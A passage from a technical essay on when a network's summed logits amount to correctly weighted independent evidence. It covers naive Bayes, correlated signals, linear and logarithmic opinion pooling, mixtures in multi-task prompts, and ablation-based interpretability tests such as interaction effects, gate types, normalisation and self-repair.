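$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid y) = g(s_1,\dots,s_n)\prod_{i=1}^{n} h_{i,y}(s_i),$$

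where *g* is the same function for every answer. The function *g* can contain any dependence between the signals, however complicated, but it drops out when we divide the probability under *a* by the probability under *b*. What remains is a product with one factor per signal, and its logarithm is a sum.

For Gaussian signals with shared correlations, *g* contains all the products like $x_1x_2$. The factors $h_{i,y}$ don't have to be probabilities, and they generally aren't the probabilities of the separate signals.

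This is the model behind logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts log-odds as a weighted sum. Its formula looks like that of naive Bayes, but Wu and colleagues point out that finding the weights is harder. We can calculate each naive Bayes weight separately, but we have to fit the logistic regression weights together, adjusting them step by step. Training a neural network also adjusts its weights together, so it could in principle arrive at the corrected ones.

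### When separate terms are not enough

If the correlation itself differs between the answers, *g* no longer cancels. In the simplest example, two signals both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whichever answer is right, but their correlation is +ρ under *a* and −ρ under *b*. Each signal alone has the same distribution under both answers, so its weight of evidence is zero. The log-odds for the pair is

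$$\frac{2\rho\,x_1x_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With ρ = 0.8, the log odds on *a* are $4.44x_1x_2$. If both readings are 1, or both are −1, the odds are about 85 to 1 in favor of *a*. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the odds are about 85 to 1 against it. The evidence depends only on the product of the readings, so adding a separate term for each reading can't recover it, however the terms are weighted.

More generally, when Gaussian signals have different means, variances and correlations under the two answers, the log-odds is the sum of a constant and multiples of each signal, each signal's square and each product of two different signals. An additive form can include the squares, because each depends on a single signal, but it can't include the products. If the signals are independent within each class and only their means and variances differ, there are no product terms, so the log-odds is still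 additive, although its terms are curved.

Exclusive-or is the equivalent for yes-or-no signals. The answer is "true" if exactly one of two bits is on. As with the two coins that may or may not match, the naive sum is always zero, but better weights wouldn't help either. Suppose the score is any sum $f_1(s_1) + f_2(s_2)$. The scores of the two true cases, (0,1) and (1,0), add up to

$$f_1(0) + f_2(1) + f_1(1) + f_2(0),$$

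and so do the scores of the two false cases, (0,0) and (1,1). The true cases can't both have positive scores while the false cases both have negative ones.

The quantity that an additive score can't reproduce is the interaction. If *L* is the log-odds for each combination of two bits, the interaction is

$$L(1,1) - L(1,0) - L(0,1) + L(0,0).$$

It is zero whenever *L* is a sum of separate terms, whatever those terms are. Measuring it in a network is therefore one way to find out whether two signals act separately.

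Domingos and Pazzani tested naive Bayes on exclusive-or with two relevant bits, six irrelevant ones and 128 training examples. It got 46.1% right, which is worse than guessing, probably because eight bits have only 256 combinations, so any accidental pattern in the half used for training tended to reverse in the half used for testing. When the program could join two bits into one signal with four possible values, accuracy rose to 100%. A network can do the same with a sub-circuit that reads both bits and adds a single term for the pair to the logits.

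Joining pairs did not solve a harder problem of the same type, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among several bits is odd or even. Accuracy was still about 44% after joining one pair, and repeated joining raised it only to about 50%.

### The chain rule

The sum that Chedid uses, where each term takes the earlier signals as given, comes from the chain rule of probability and is exact even for exclusive-or. For two signals and two answers, it is

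$$\log\frac{P(s_1,s_2\mid a)}{P(s_1,s_2\mid b)} = \log\frac{P(s_1\mid a)}{P(s_1\mid b)} + \log\frac{P(s_2\mid a,s_1)}{P(s_2\mid b,s_1)}.$$

The second term is the weight of the second signal given the first. It is zero when the second signal is a copy of the first. When the answer is the exclusive-or of the two signals, the first term is zero and the second determines the answer.

The chain rule also explains the negative weight in the Gaussian example. After we see $x_1$, the best prediction of $x_2$ is $0.8x_1 - 0.3$ if the answer is *a* and $0.8x_1 + 0.3$ if it is *b*, so an $x_2$ above $0.8x_1$ favours *b*. The remaining variance is 0.36, so the second term is $-1.67(x_2 - 0.8x_1)$. Adding the first term, $2x_1$, gives $3.33x_1 - 1.67x_2$, as before.

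The separate terms of this sum depend on the order in which we take the signals. Take the readings 0.2 and 1 from above. If we start with the first signal, its term is +0.4 and the second signal's is −1.4. If we start with the second signal, its term is +1.0 and the first signal's is −2.0. Both orders add up to −1.0, but the second signal opposes *a* in the first order and supports it in the other. So when signals are dependent, the amount of evidence each one provides has no single value, even if we know all the probabilities exactly.

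The full chain rule is impractical when there are many signals. With twenty yes-or-no signals, the last term alone depends on over half a million combinations of the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues describe naive Bayes as the extreme simplification, in which each signal's probability doesn't depend on any of the others. A Markov model simplifies less, letting each signal depend on the one before it. Its log-odds is still a sum, but most of the terms depend on two signals.

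### Why naive Bayes often decides correctly

Naive Bayes often does well even though it assumes that signals are independent given the answer, which is rarely true of real data. *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviews the evidence for the folklore that this simple rule is often more effective than sophisticated ones, along with theoretical explanations for why it would be.

Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three more elaborate learning programs on 28 data sets. It was more accurate than C4.5, a leading program for building decision trees, on 19 of them and less accurate on 9. The data sets contained plenty of dependence between features. In the Labor data set, every feature depended substantially on some other feature within the classes, yet naive Bayes classified 91.3% of examples correctly, more than any of the other three programs. Across the data sets, the average amount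 of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes's accuracy compared with that of each other program.

Their explanation is that accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score. Suppose the true probability of an answer is 51% and naive Bayes gives it 99%. The log-odds is 4.60 instead of 0.04, more than a hundred times too large, but naive Bayes still picks the more likely answer. The overconfidence does increase the cross-entropy loss, which in cases like this one would average 2.26 with the naive probability and 0.69 with the true one.

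They also prove that naive Bayes decides correctly about any conjunction ("A and B and C") when all combinations of features are equally common. With two features, it gives a probability of 75% to a case that certainly qualifies. By the same formulas, with ten features it gives only 50.3%. The decision is still right, but the probability is useless. (Dependence has made the classifier underconfident here, as it did in the divisibility-by-6 example.)

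This explains how wrong probabilities can lead to right decisions, but not why they do so often. Domingos and Pazzani calculate that naive Bayes makes the best decision in half the volume of the space of possible probabilities. That is a weak result, since choosing at random would also agree with the better answer half the time. Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017), in *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, raise a similar objection and look at how the errors combine. For two signals, the correct log-odds minus the naive one is

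$$\log\frac{P(s_1,s_2\mid a)}{P(s_1\mid a)P(s_2\mid a)} - \log\frac{P(s_1,s_2\mid b)}{P(s_1\mid b)P(s_2\mid b)}.$$

Each logarithm measures how much more common this combination is under one answer than independence would imply. If the combination is equally over-represented under both answers, the two errors cancel and the naive sum is exact for that combination, however strong the dependence. With more signals, Stephens and colleagues show that errors from different groups can also cancel each other, or add up. Probabilities under each answer must add up to 1, so if the naive product is too high for some combinations, it must be too low for others.

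Wu and colleagues give more practical reasons why naive Bayes can work well despite correlated signals. Analysts have often removed the most strongly correlated signals beforehand. Ignoring interactions also leaves fewer quantities to estimate, which makes the results less sensitive to chance patterns in a small sample. Domingos and Pazzani demonstrated this second effect on artificial problems where C4.5 would reach 100% accuracy with enough data and naive Bayes would never get above about 70%. With up to about 1,000 training examples, naive Bayes was still more accurate. This advantage disappears as the data grow, so it is weak evidence about a network trained on billions of examples.

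Treating the most strongly dependent pair of signals as one can make a naive sum less accurate. In another of Domingos and Pazzani's experiments, on an artificial concept with six features, naive Bayes classified 92.8% of examples correctly. Joining the two most dependent features reduced this to 90.1%, while joining the two least dependent ones raised it to 96.9%. The least dependent pair interacted in determining the answer, which separate terms couldn't express. A strong correlation inside a network is therefore not enough to show where its sum goes wrong.

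The probabilities are usually the weak point. In the lecture notes *Naive Bayes*, Patterson (2001) warns that they are often unrealistically close to 0 or 1, as one would expect from double counting. Stephens and colleagues cite studies that found the same weakness, but also one in which naive Bayes estimated probabilities as well as more general models did. They use health care to show why the probabilities matter. About 1% of patients may account for 30% of costs, and a classifier is unlikely to be accurate enough to place any particular person in so small a group. It is more useful to know each patient's risk relative to the others, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't provide even if it is right 99% of the time.

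## When should probabilities be averaged instead?

We should average probabilities, rather than add logits, when only one of the sources applies to the case at hand and we don't know which. Correlated signals can still be added as logits, but they need different weights.

Suppose a patient has one of three equally common diseases, A, B or C. The results of a blood test and a scan are independent given the disease. The first two rows show the probability of each disease given one result alone.

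| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Scan | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Product | 3.7% | 3.7% | 92.7% |
| Equal mixture | 30.5% | 30.5% | 39% |

Here, we should multiply the probabilities. The blood test nearly rules out B and the scan nearly rules out A, so C is very likely, although neither result alone made it the most likely.

Now suppose instead that the two rows come from two patients' blood tests and the labels have fallen off. One report belongs to our patient and the other to a stranger from the same population, so each is equally likely to be our patient's. If the reports give answer *y* the probabilities *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*), the correct probability is

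$$P(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(y),$$

which is 39% for C. The product's 93% would be a mistake, because nobody has had both results.

With lost labels, the average cross-entropy loss is 1.09 for the mixture and 2.05 for the product. With two tests on one patient, it is 0.96 for the mixture and 0.31 for the product. In these examples, averaging by mistake raises the loss less than multiplying by mistake. An equal mixture gives every answer at least half the probability that either source gives it, so its loss is at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) above the better source's. There is no limit on how far the product's loss can rise above the better source's.

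### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians call this problem opinion pooling, and the classic review is *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986). The two classical rules use weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. A linear pool averages the probabilities, $P(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$. A logarithmic pool averages their logarithms and rescales, so that $P(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$. If everyone gives the same probabilities, both rules leave them unchanged.

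A linear pool calculates an event's probability only from the probabilities that the sources gave that event. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) cites proofs that with three or more possible answers, no other rule has this property and also preserves unanimous opinions. In our example, both sources give C 39%, so every linear pool does too. An equally weighted logarithmic pool gives C 72%, because each source almost rules out one of the other two answers. If both sources had instead split the remaining 61% evenly between A and B, the logarithmic pool would also give C 39%.

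A different advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it commutes with Bayesian updating. Suppose every source learns a new fact that is three times as likely under A as under B or C. We can pool the opinions and then update on the fact, or update each opinion and then pool. The probability of A under each order is as follows.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 57% | 42% |
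| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 33% | 33% |
| Product | 10% | 25% |

If *L*(*y*) is the likelihood of the new fact under answer *y*, then

$$\prod_i \big(p_i(y)\,L(y)\big)^{w_i} = L(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The shared fact counts once if the weights add up to 1. Adding the logits of *n* sources gives each a weight of 1, so a fact they all used counts *n* times. That is why the product gives A 25% instead of 10%.

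The linear pool fails for another reason. It keeps its weights fixed, but a mixture can handle new evidence correctly only if the weights change too. In the case of the lost labels, the correct answer is 57%. The new fact favours A, so it is also evidence that the report favouring A is our patient's, and the weights should move from 50/50 to 68/32. Averaging the updated opinions with these new weights also gives 57%.

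### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it. They recommend multiplying, with a correction for the shared prior, when each person also has private information. For the ten forecasters who each gave odds of 2 to 1, the logarithmic pool is right if they all read the same newspaper report, and multiplying is right if their evidence was independent.

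Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules give the same result whether one person learns a fact before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Their proof treats each person's opinion as if that person had started with equal probabilities for all answers and then seen evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to the opinion. If the group learns this evidence after pooling instead, the group's probabilities are multiplied by that opinion. Repeating this for each person gives the product of all the opinions.

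Most real cases lie in between, and Dietrich and List say neither rule is right for them. The equally correlated Gaussian signals discussed earlier are one such case. With even prior odds, each signal's log-odds should be weighted by 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). This weight falls from 1 at a correlation of 0, which gives full addition, to 1/*n* at a correlation of 1, which gives an equally weighted logarithmic pool.

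Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be a fair procedure but isn't justified as a way of finding the truth. Their conclusion is reasonable for a panel of experts who all have evidence about the same question, but it doesn't apply to the lost labels, where averaging follows from the rules of probability.

### How a network that adds logits can output a mixture

To output a mixture, a network needs logits of

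$$z_y = \log \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y),$$

give or take a constant. In general, the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per source. Suppose two sources each give "yes" either 99% or 50%. In an equal mixture, the log-odds of "yes" is 4.60 if both give 99%, 1.07 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The interaction is about 2.5 nats, and no sum of separate terms can have an interaction.

The network can still get the right answer by mixing the probabilities earlier. A component that reads both of our patient's possible reports could compute the scores −1.19, −1.19 and −0.94, which are the logarithms of the mixture's probabilities, and write them as a single term. Attention and MLP layers are non-linear, so they can at least approximate this calculation. Averaging two vectors just before the unembedding wouldn't work. The unembedding is linear if we hold the normalisation fixed, so this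 would average the logits and produce a logarithmic pool, with C at 72%.

Adding logits can produce the same output as a mixture when the sources favor different answers. Suppose a prompt ends with *Italy*, and it's unclear whether to give the capital or the continent. If one sub-circuit adds 20 to the logit of *Rome* and another adds 20 to the logit of *Europe*, each answer gets about 50%, just as in an equal mixture. So we can't tell from this split which operation produced it. When sources agree, the results differ. If two of three equally likely tasks lead to the same answer, a mixture gives that answer odds of 2 to 1, while adding 20 for each task gives it odds of nearly 500 million to 1.

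### Several tasks in one prompt

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied prompts with this kind of ambiguity. Each prompt mixed 20 worked examples of each of several tasks in random order and ended with an unanswered question. In one set of prompts, the tasks were to add two numbers and write the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the question 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

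Xiong and colleagues tested three language models on four such sets of tasks. In every set, each model typically gave a noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The researchers describe the output as approximately a mixture, with each task's answers weighted by the probability of that task given the prompt, though they call this an over-simplification. The tasks had equal shares of the prompt, but their weights were often far from equal. GPT-3.5 gave much more weight to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent or writing its name in uppercase, and when the tasks were to give a word's first or last letter, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

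Xiong and colleagues found cleaner evidence in a smaller experiment. They trained a network with about 86 million parameters to copy one character from a string of eight, with all the examples in each training prompt using the same position. When they tested it on prompts that mixed examples for the second and sixth positions, its probabilities roughly matched the proportions of the examples, with about 50% for each answer when the examples were evenly divided.

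The network behaved roughly as if every question, including the last, had its own randomly chosen task, although its training prompts never mixed tasks. With 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, that assumption gives odds of 12 to 8 for the first task. If we instead treated the examples as independent evidence about a single task, and each example were 99 times as likely under its own task as under the other, multiplying the likelihood ratios would give odds of $99^4$, or about 96 million to 1.

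Xiong and colleagues also prove that a transformer with seven layers can weight tasks in this way. In their construction, separate attention heads carry out each task on every example and compare the result with the given answer, producing a 1 for a match and a 0 for a mismatch. The network averages these numbers over the examples and uses the averages to weight each task's prediction for the final question. This happens before the output, so a network with a softmax output must also convert the weights to logarithms. Using 0.75 and 0.25 directly as the logits of two answers would give probabilities of 62% and 38%. The proof shows only that suitable network parameters exist, and training may not find them.

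Xiong and colleagues studied task vectors, the internal vectors that represent the task a prompt calls for. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that depended on the proportions of the examples. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model divide its probability between the two tasks. However, the model gave irrelevant answers more probability than it did with real mixed prompts, and the division followed the weights less closely. Xiong and colleagues therefore acknowledge that averaging task vectors is only part of the explanation.

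They found that the mixture usually disappears after the first token of the answer, and the model then continues with only one task. They call this "generation collapse" and treat it as a limitation, but a correct mixture should also collapse. Once an answer begins with a French word, the probability that the task is addition in French rises to nearly 100%, just as the new fact about our patient changed the weights of the two reports.

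### Does multiplying probabilities cause hallucination?

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) connects adding logits with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false or invented things convincingly. An early version claims that a language model that never hallucinates is impossible. The revised version includes a theorem about transformers that starts from the product-of-experts identity.

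The identity is correct. Karpowicz then sets up an account in which each component, or "channel", pays the cross-entropy loss that its own logits would incur if put through the softmax alone, and the whole network's loss counts as a credit. If $Z_c$ is the sum of the exponentials of component *c*'s logits, and *Z* is the same sum for the total logits, the balance is

$$\Gamma = \sum_c \log Z_c - \log Z.$$

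Karpowicz proves that Γ is always positive when there are at least two components and two tokens. Multiplying the $Z_c$ together gives a sum with one positive term for every way of picking a token from each component, while $Z$ includes only the terms where the same token is picked from every component.

This makes Γ a poor measure of unjustified confidence. If two components both write zero for each of six tokens, the output gives every token the same probability. That is the least confident output possible, but Γ is log 6, or 1.79 nats. Adding a third component that writes only zeros doubles Γ without changing the output.

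Karpowicz's own example is a tiny hand-built transformer that continues "The quick brown". One attention head adds 1.5 to the logit of *fox*, and another adds 0.6 to the logit of *dog*. Adding these to the logits from the embedding and the MLP layer gives *fox* a probability of 31.6%, so the network is less confident than the first head alone, which would give *fox* 47%. Γ is still 5.56 nats, and 5.27 of those would remain even if all four components agreed perfectly and the output stayed the same.

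A positive Γ also doesn't show that an output lacks support. If we use the logarithms of the blood test's and scan's probabilities as logits, Γ is 1.81 nats. The resulting 93% for C is exactly right if both results belong to our patient, but badly wrong if one belongs to a stranger. The numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases using Γ or anything else calculated from those numbers alone.

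Averaging creates a similar imbalance. Karpowicz shows that when the sources give different probabilities to the correct answer, the mixture's loss differs from the weighted average of the sources' losses. If the correct answer is A, our two sources have an average loss of 2.56, while their equal mixture has a loss of 1.19. An imbalance therefore can't single out multiplication as the cause of hallucination.

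Karpowicz concedes much of this in the revised paper. It describes Γ as a diagnostic of the paper's own bookkeeping that doesn't determine whether an answer is factually supported, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. A separate impossibility theorem in the paper comes from auction theory and depends on its own assumptions about components that share the same relevant facts. Karpowicz also mentions the risk of double counting. Whether double counting makes a real model overconfident depends on how much the components' evidence overlaps and whether training has reduced their weights to compensate.

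## How can one test whether a network adds independent evidence?

Each of the three claims about a sum of logits needs its own test. We can check that the terms add up by comparing their total with the margin the network produced. Every transformer passes this test, so a mismatch larger than rounding error means that we left something out. We have to intervene in the network to find out whether the terms are separate. We have to compare the terms with the right answers to find out whether they are correctly weighted independent evidence.

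### Removing two components, singly and together

Run the network four times on the same prompt: intact, without one component, without the other, and without either. If *L* is the margin in each run, the interaction is

$$L(\text{both present}) - L(\text{first removed}) - L(\text{second removed}) + L(\text{both removed}).$$

This is the earlier formula for two bits, with "present" and "removed" in place of 1 and 0. Here are three possible results, in nats.

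| | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Redundant | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 | −3.0 |
| Jointly required | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +3.0 |

In the additive case, removing the first component causes a drop of 1.5 nats whether the second is present (4.0 to 2.5) or absent (2.2 to 0.7). If the components are redundant, each is nearly sufficient alone, so removing one causes a drop of at most 0.2 nats and removing both causes a drop of 3.3. If both components are required, removing either one causes a drop of over 3 nats, and removing the other as well has little further effect. The same pattern appears when one component works only by feeding the other.

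The measurement has to use logit differences. On the probability scale, the four margins in the additive row become 98.2%, 92.4%, 90.0% and 66.8%, which gives an interaction of about −0.17. Removing the first component lowers the probability by 6 percentage points if the second is present and by 23 if it is absent. The components look partly redundant only because the same change in logit difference changes the probability less when it is near 100%.

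It is also best to compute the interaction for each prompt before averaging. An interaction of +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half averages to zero, even though the components don't act separately on any prompt.

Researchers don't agree on what to call the two kinds of interaction. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets of particles. Removing two heads in its first layer together reduced the margin by 0.73, while removing each one alone produced reductions that added up to 2.24. The paper calls the heads redundant because the joint damage is smaller than the sum. By the formula above, however, the interaction is +1.51, on the "jointly required" side. For at least one of the heads, removing it alone must reduce the margin by 1.12 or more. Removing both therefore does less harm than removing that head alone,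 which we would not expect if the other head were a spare. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses "redundancy" in the same sense for medical language models. Comparing the four margins is safer than relying on the label.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to the connections inside a network. It distinguishes three kinds of gate, according to how a component combines inputs from several others. In an AND gate, the component is active only if all its inputs are. In an OR gate, any one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

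They illustrate the gates with a toy transformer in which two heads write to the same place and a non-linear unit reads their sum, *x*. If each head writes 1, the unit max(0, *x* − 1) is an AND gate, since it outputs 1 if both heads are present and 0 otherwise. The unit 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) is an OR gate. For an ADDER gate, the heads write 1 and 1.5 and the unit is max(0, *x*), which outputs 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with one. The heads' outputs add in all three cases, and the unit that reads the sum determines the type of gate.

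Chen and colleagues intervene in two directions to tell the gates apart. Noising starts from a normal prompt and replaces a component's activation with its value on an altered prompt. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores the component's value from the normal prompt. Applying both to the first component in the earlier table has these effects.

| | Removing it while the second is present | Restoring it while the second is absent |
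|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Jointly required | 3.1 | 0.1 |

Noising one component at a time therefore misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. The difference between the two columns is the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for one component and the rest of the network. The usual noising estimate of a component's importance equals the denoising estimate plus the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it.

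Chen and colleagues search for important connections by noising and by denoising separately. They classify a connection as AND if they find it only by noising, OR if they find it only by denoising, and ADDER if they find it both ways. This is looser than the interaction test, because a connection with an effect of 3 in one direction and 1 in the other could count as ADDER despite an interaction of 2.

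They tested the classification on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, where the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with *Mary*. For each receiver, they removed one or two connections at random, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the output changed. In AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

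This fits the definitions, but it doesn't show that the ADDER connections add in logits, because Chen and colleagues measured the change in output by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the additive row above, with only two possible answers, removing one component produces a KL divergence from the intact output of 0.03 or 0.05, depending on which is removed, and removing both produces 0.33. The joint effect is nearly four times the sum of the separate ones, even though the interaction on the margin is exactly zero.

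Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contribute the most to the output. This gives some support to the idea that networks add up separate terms, but the classification may partly explain the result, since the connections with the largest effects are the most likely to appear in both searches. Connections in OR gates nearly always came from heads with the same function, while those in AND gates usually came from heads with different functions.

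Chen and colleagues warn that the proportions of the three gates depend heavily on the method used to find them. A greedy search, which keeps every connection whose effect exceeds a threshold, found nearly equal numbers of each. A method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections than AND or OR ones. The proportions also change if noising keeps many more connections than denoising, because some ADDER connections are then labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two numbers equal. We therefore can't use these counts to determine what fraction of a network is additive.

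Testing every pair of components soon requires many experiments, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes intervening on groups of components and fitting an additive formula to the results. If the formula predicts the effects of new combinations well enough, it needs no interaction terms. For a measure of refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive formula explained 98% of the variation in new combinations, and adding pairs did not detectably improve it. The formula for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task did need an interaction term. The most useful one linked the heads that promote the right name with heads that work against it.

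### Comparing the terms with the right answers

A network can pass the interaction test and still count evidence twice. In the earlier example, two sub-circuits each add 1.39 nats for the same signal. The margin is 2.77 with both, 1.39 with only one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero even though the network is overconfident.

Now suppose the second sub-circuit adds its 1.39 nats only when the first is missing. The margin is 1.39 with both sub-circuits or either one alone, and 0 with neither, so the interaction is −1.39. Yet the intact network gives exactly the right probability. A result of "redundant" or "additive" in the ablation test therefore doesn't show whether the network double counts.

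Ablation and direct logit attribution aren't enough to determine whether a network adds independent evidence, because neither uses the true answers. If we doubled every logit in an additive network, each contribution would double and the interactions would stay at zero, so we couldn't tell from these measurements that the network had become overconfident.

To test for independent evidence, one can collect many new examples in which the right answer is either *a* or *b*. The examples should be new because the network may have memorised answers from its training data. For each example, one records the contribution $t_i$ of every sub-circuit to the margin of *a* over *b*. One then measures the correlation between contributions separately for the examples where *a* is right and those where *b* is right. If the evidence is independent, both correlations should be close to zero.

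If all the examples were pooled, even signals that are independent given the answer would be correlated, like the bed and the father in Turing's example. A correlation of zero within each class isn't quite enough to show independence, because two contributions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in a more complicated way.

Next, use logistic regression to predict the right answer from the contributions. This finds the constant *c* and the slopes $\beta_i$ that give the best fit for

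$$\log\frac{P(a \mid t_1,\dots,t_n)}{P(b \mid t_1,\dots,t_n)} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i t_i.$$

If each contribution is the true weight of evidence from its signal, and the signals are independent given the answer, Bayes' rule gives this formula with every slope equal to 1 and *c* equal to the prior log-odds. It helps to fit each contribution alone as well as all of them together. The table shows the slopes we would get for two signals with means of ±1 and ±0.5, each with a variance of 1. In the last two rows, their correlation within each class is 0.8, as in the earlier example.

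| What the network does | Slopes, each fitted alone | Slopes, fitted together | Correlation of contributions within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correct weights of independent signals | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Adds double the correct weights of independent signals | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Adds the stand-alone weights of correlated signals | 1, 1 | 1.67, −1.67 | 0.8 |
| Adds weights corrected for the correlation | 0.6, −0.6 | 1, 1 | −0.8 |

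The last row shows why slopes near 1 in the joint fit aren't enough. That network's contributions, $3.33x_1$ and $-1.67x_2$, add up to the right total. But the separate fits show that they aren't the weights independent signals would have on their own. A network satisfies the third claim only if the slopes are near 1 in both fits and the contributions are independent within each class.

With more signals, overlap shows up as slopes below 1. If a network gives each of ten equally good Gaussian signals its stand-alone weight, and the signals have a correlation of 0.3, the joint fit will give each a slope of 1/3.7, or about 0.27. If two contributions are exact copies, the regression can't separate their slopes, but the slopes will add up to 1 instead of 2. The joint fit should also include the rest of the network's margin as one more contribution, since a sub-circuit may overlap with parts of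 the network we haven't singled out.

### Normalisation

The normalisation step before the unembedding can make components interact that otherwise wouldn't. In the miniature transformer from the first section, holding the scale ρ fixed gives different margins from letting the network recompute it.

| | Both present | Head removed | MLP layer removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
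| Scale fixed at 5 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Scale recomputed | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

Neither component reads the other's output, and no later component responds. The entire −1.1 comes from dividing by a different number in each run.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this effect. Let *S* be the scale before a component is ablated, *S′* the scale afterwards, *z* the original logit and Δ*d* the change in the component's direct contribution. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

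$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d.$$

The formula works for margins too. For the head in the miniature example, the change is (2.5 − 1) × 2.6 − 2.5 × 2.2 = −1.6, which reduces the margin from 2.6 to 1.0. Ablation usually shrinks the stream, so *S′* is smaller than *S* and the remaining terms grow. Even a small change in scale can matter because it multiplies the whole logit. If the logit is 15 and the scale falls by 2%, the rescaling adds 0.3, which could hide most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.4.

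Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, on the 2% of tokens where that head contributes most, though they call this only a rough indication. Other measurements are much lower. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, intervened on single neurons in four larger models and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

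The usual remedy is to fix the scale at its value in the intact run. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also do this when they trace contributions through a network in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. With the scale fixed, the test measures what the components write, but if the scale is free to change, it measures what the network would do without them. It makes sense to report both results.

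Fixing the scale within each prompt only partly solves the problem, because the scale still varies between prompts. A sub-circuit that writes the same vector on two prompts contributes less to the margin on the prompt where the rest of the stream is larger. Its term therefore depends on more than its own signal, so a transformer with this kind of normalisation can satisfy the second claim only approximately.

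### Later components that compensate

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often compensate for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect* when they ablated single attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

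Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair after removing individual heads in several families of models, on text like their training data. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the logit of the right answer.

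In a well-known example from GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy *Mary* to the output in the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the margin of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which clearly indicates redundancy.

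To check that the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact run. The margin dropped by a further 0.57. Freezing is a good way to find out where an interaction comes from, but freezing too much makes the test uninformative. If we freeze the normalisation and every later component, and neither of the two ablated components feeds the other, the margin becomes a plain sum of what the components write, so the interaction is zero in any transformer.

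Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that routinely cancel part of an earlier component's output, so it may be misleading to think of the compensating parts as emergency backups. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This counts as self-repair of 0.7, even though no new component has become active.

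Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation. They studied models judging whether statements were true or false, in which one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied this core signal gradually, rather than deleting it, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite verdict. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line as the signal changed, whereas emergency backups would have done nothing until the signal became weak and then switched on. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the core signal. Lines fitted at three strengths of the signal predicted most of the variation at two strengths in between.

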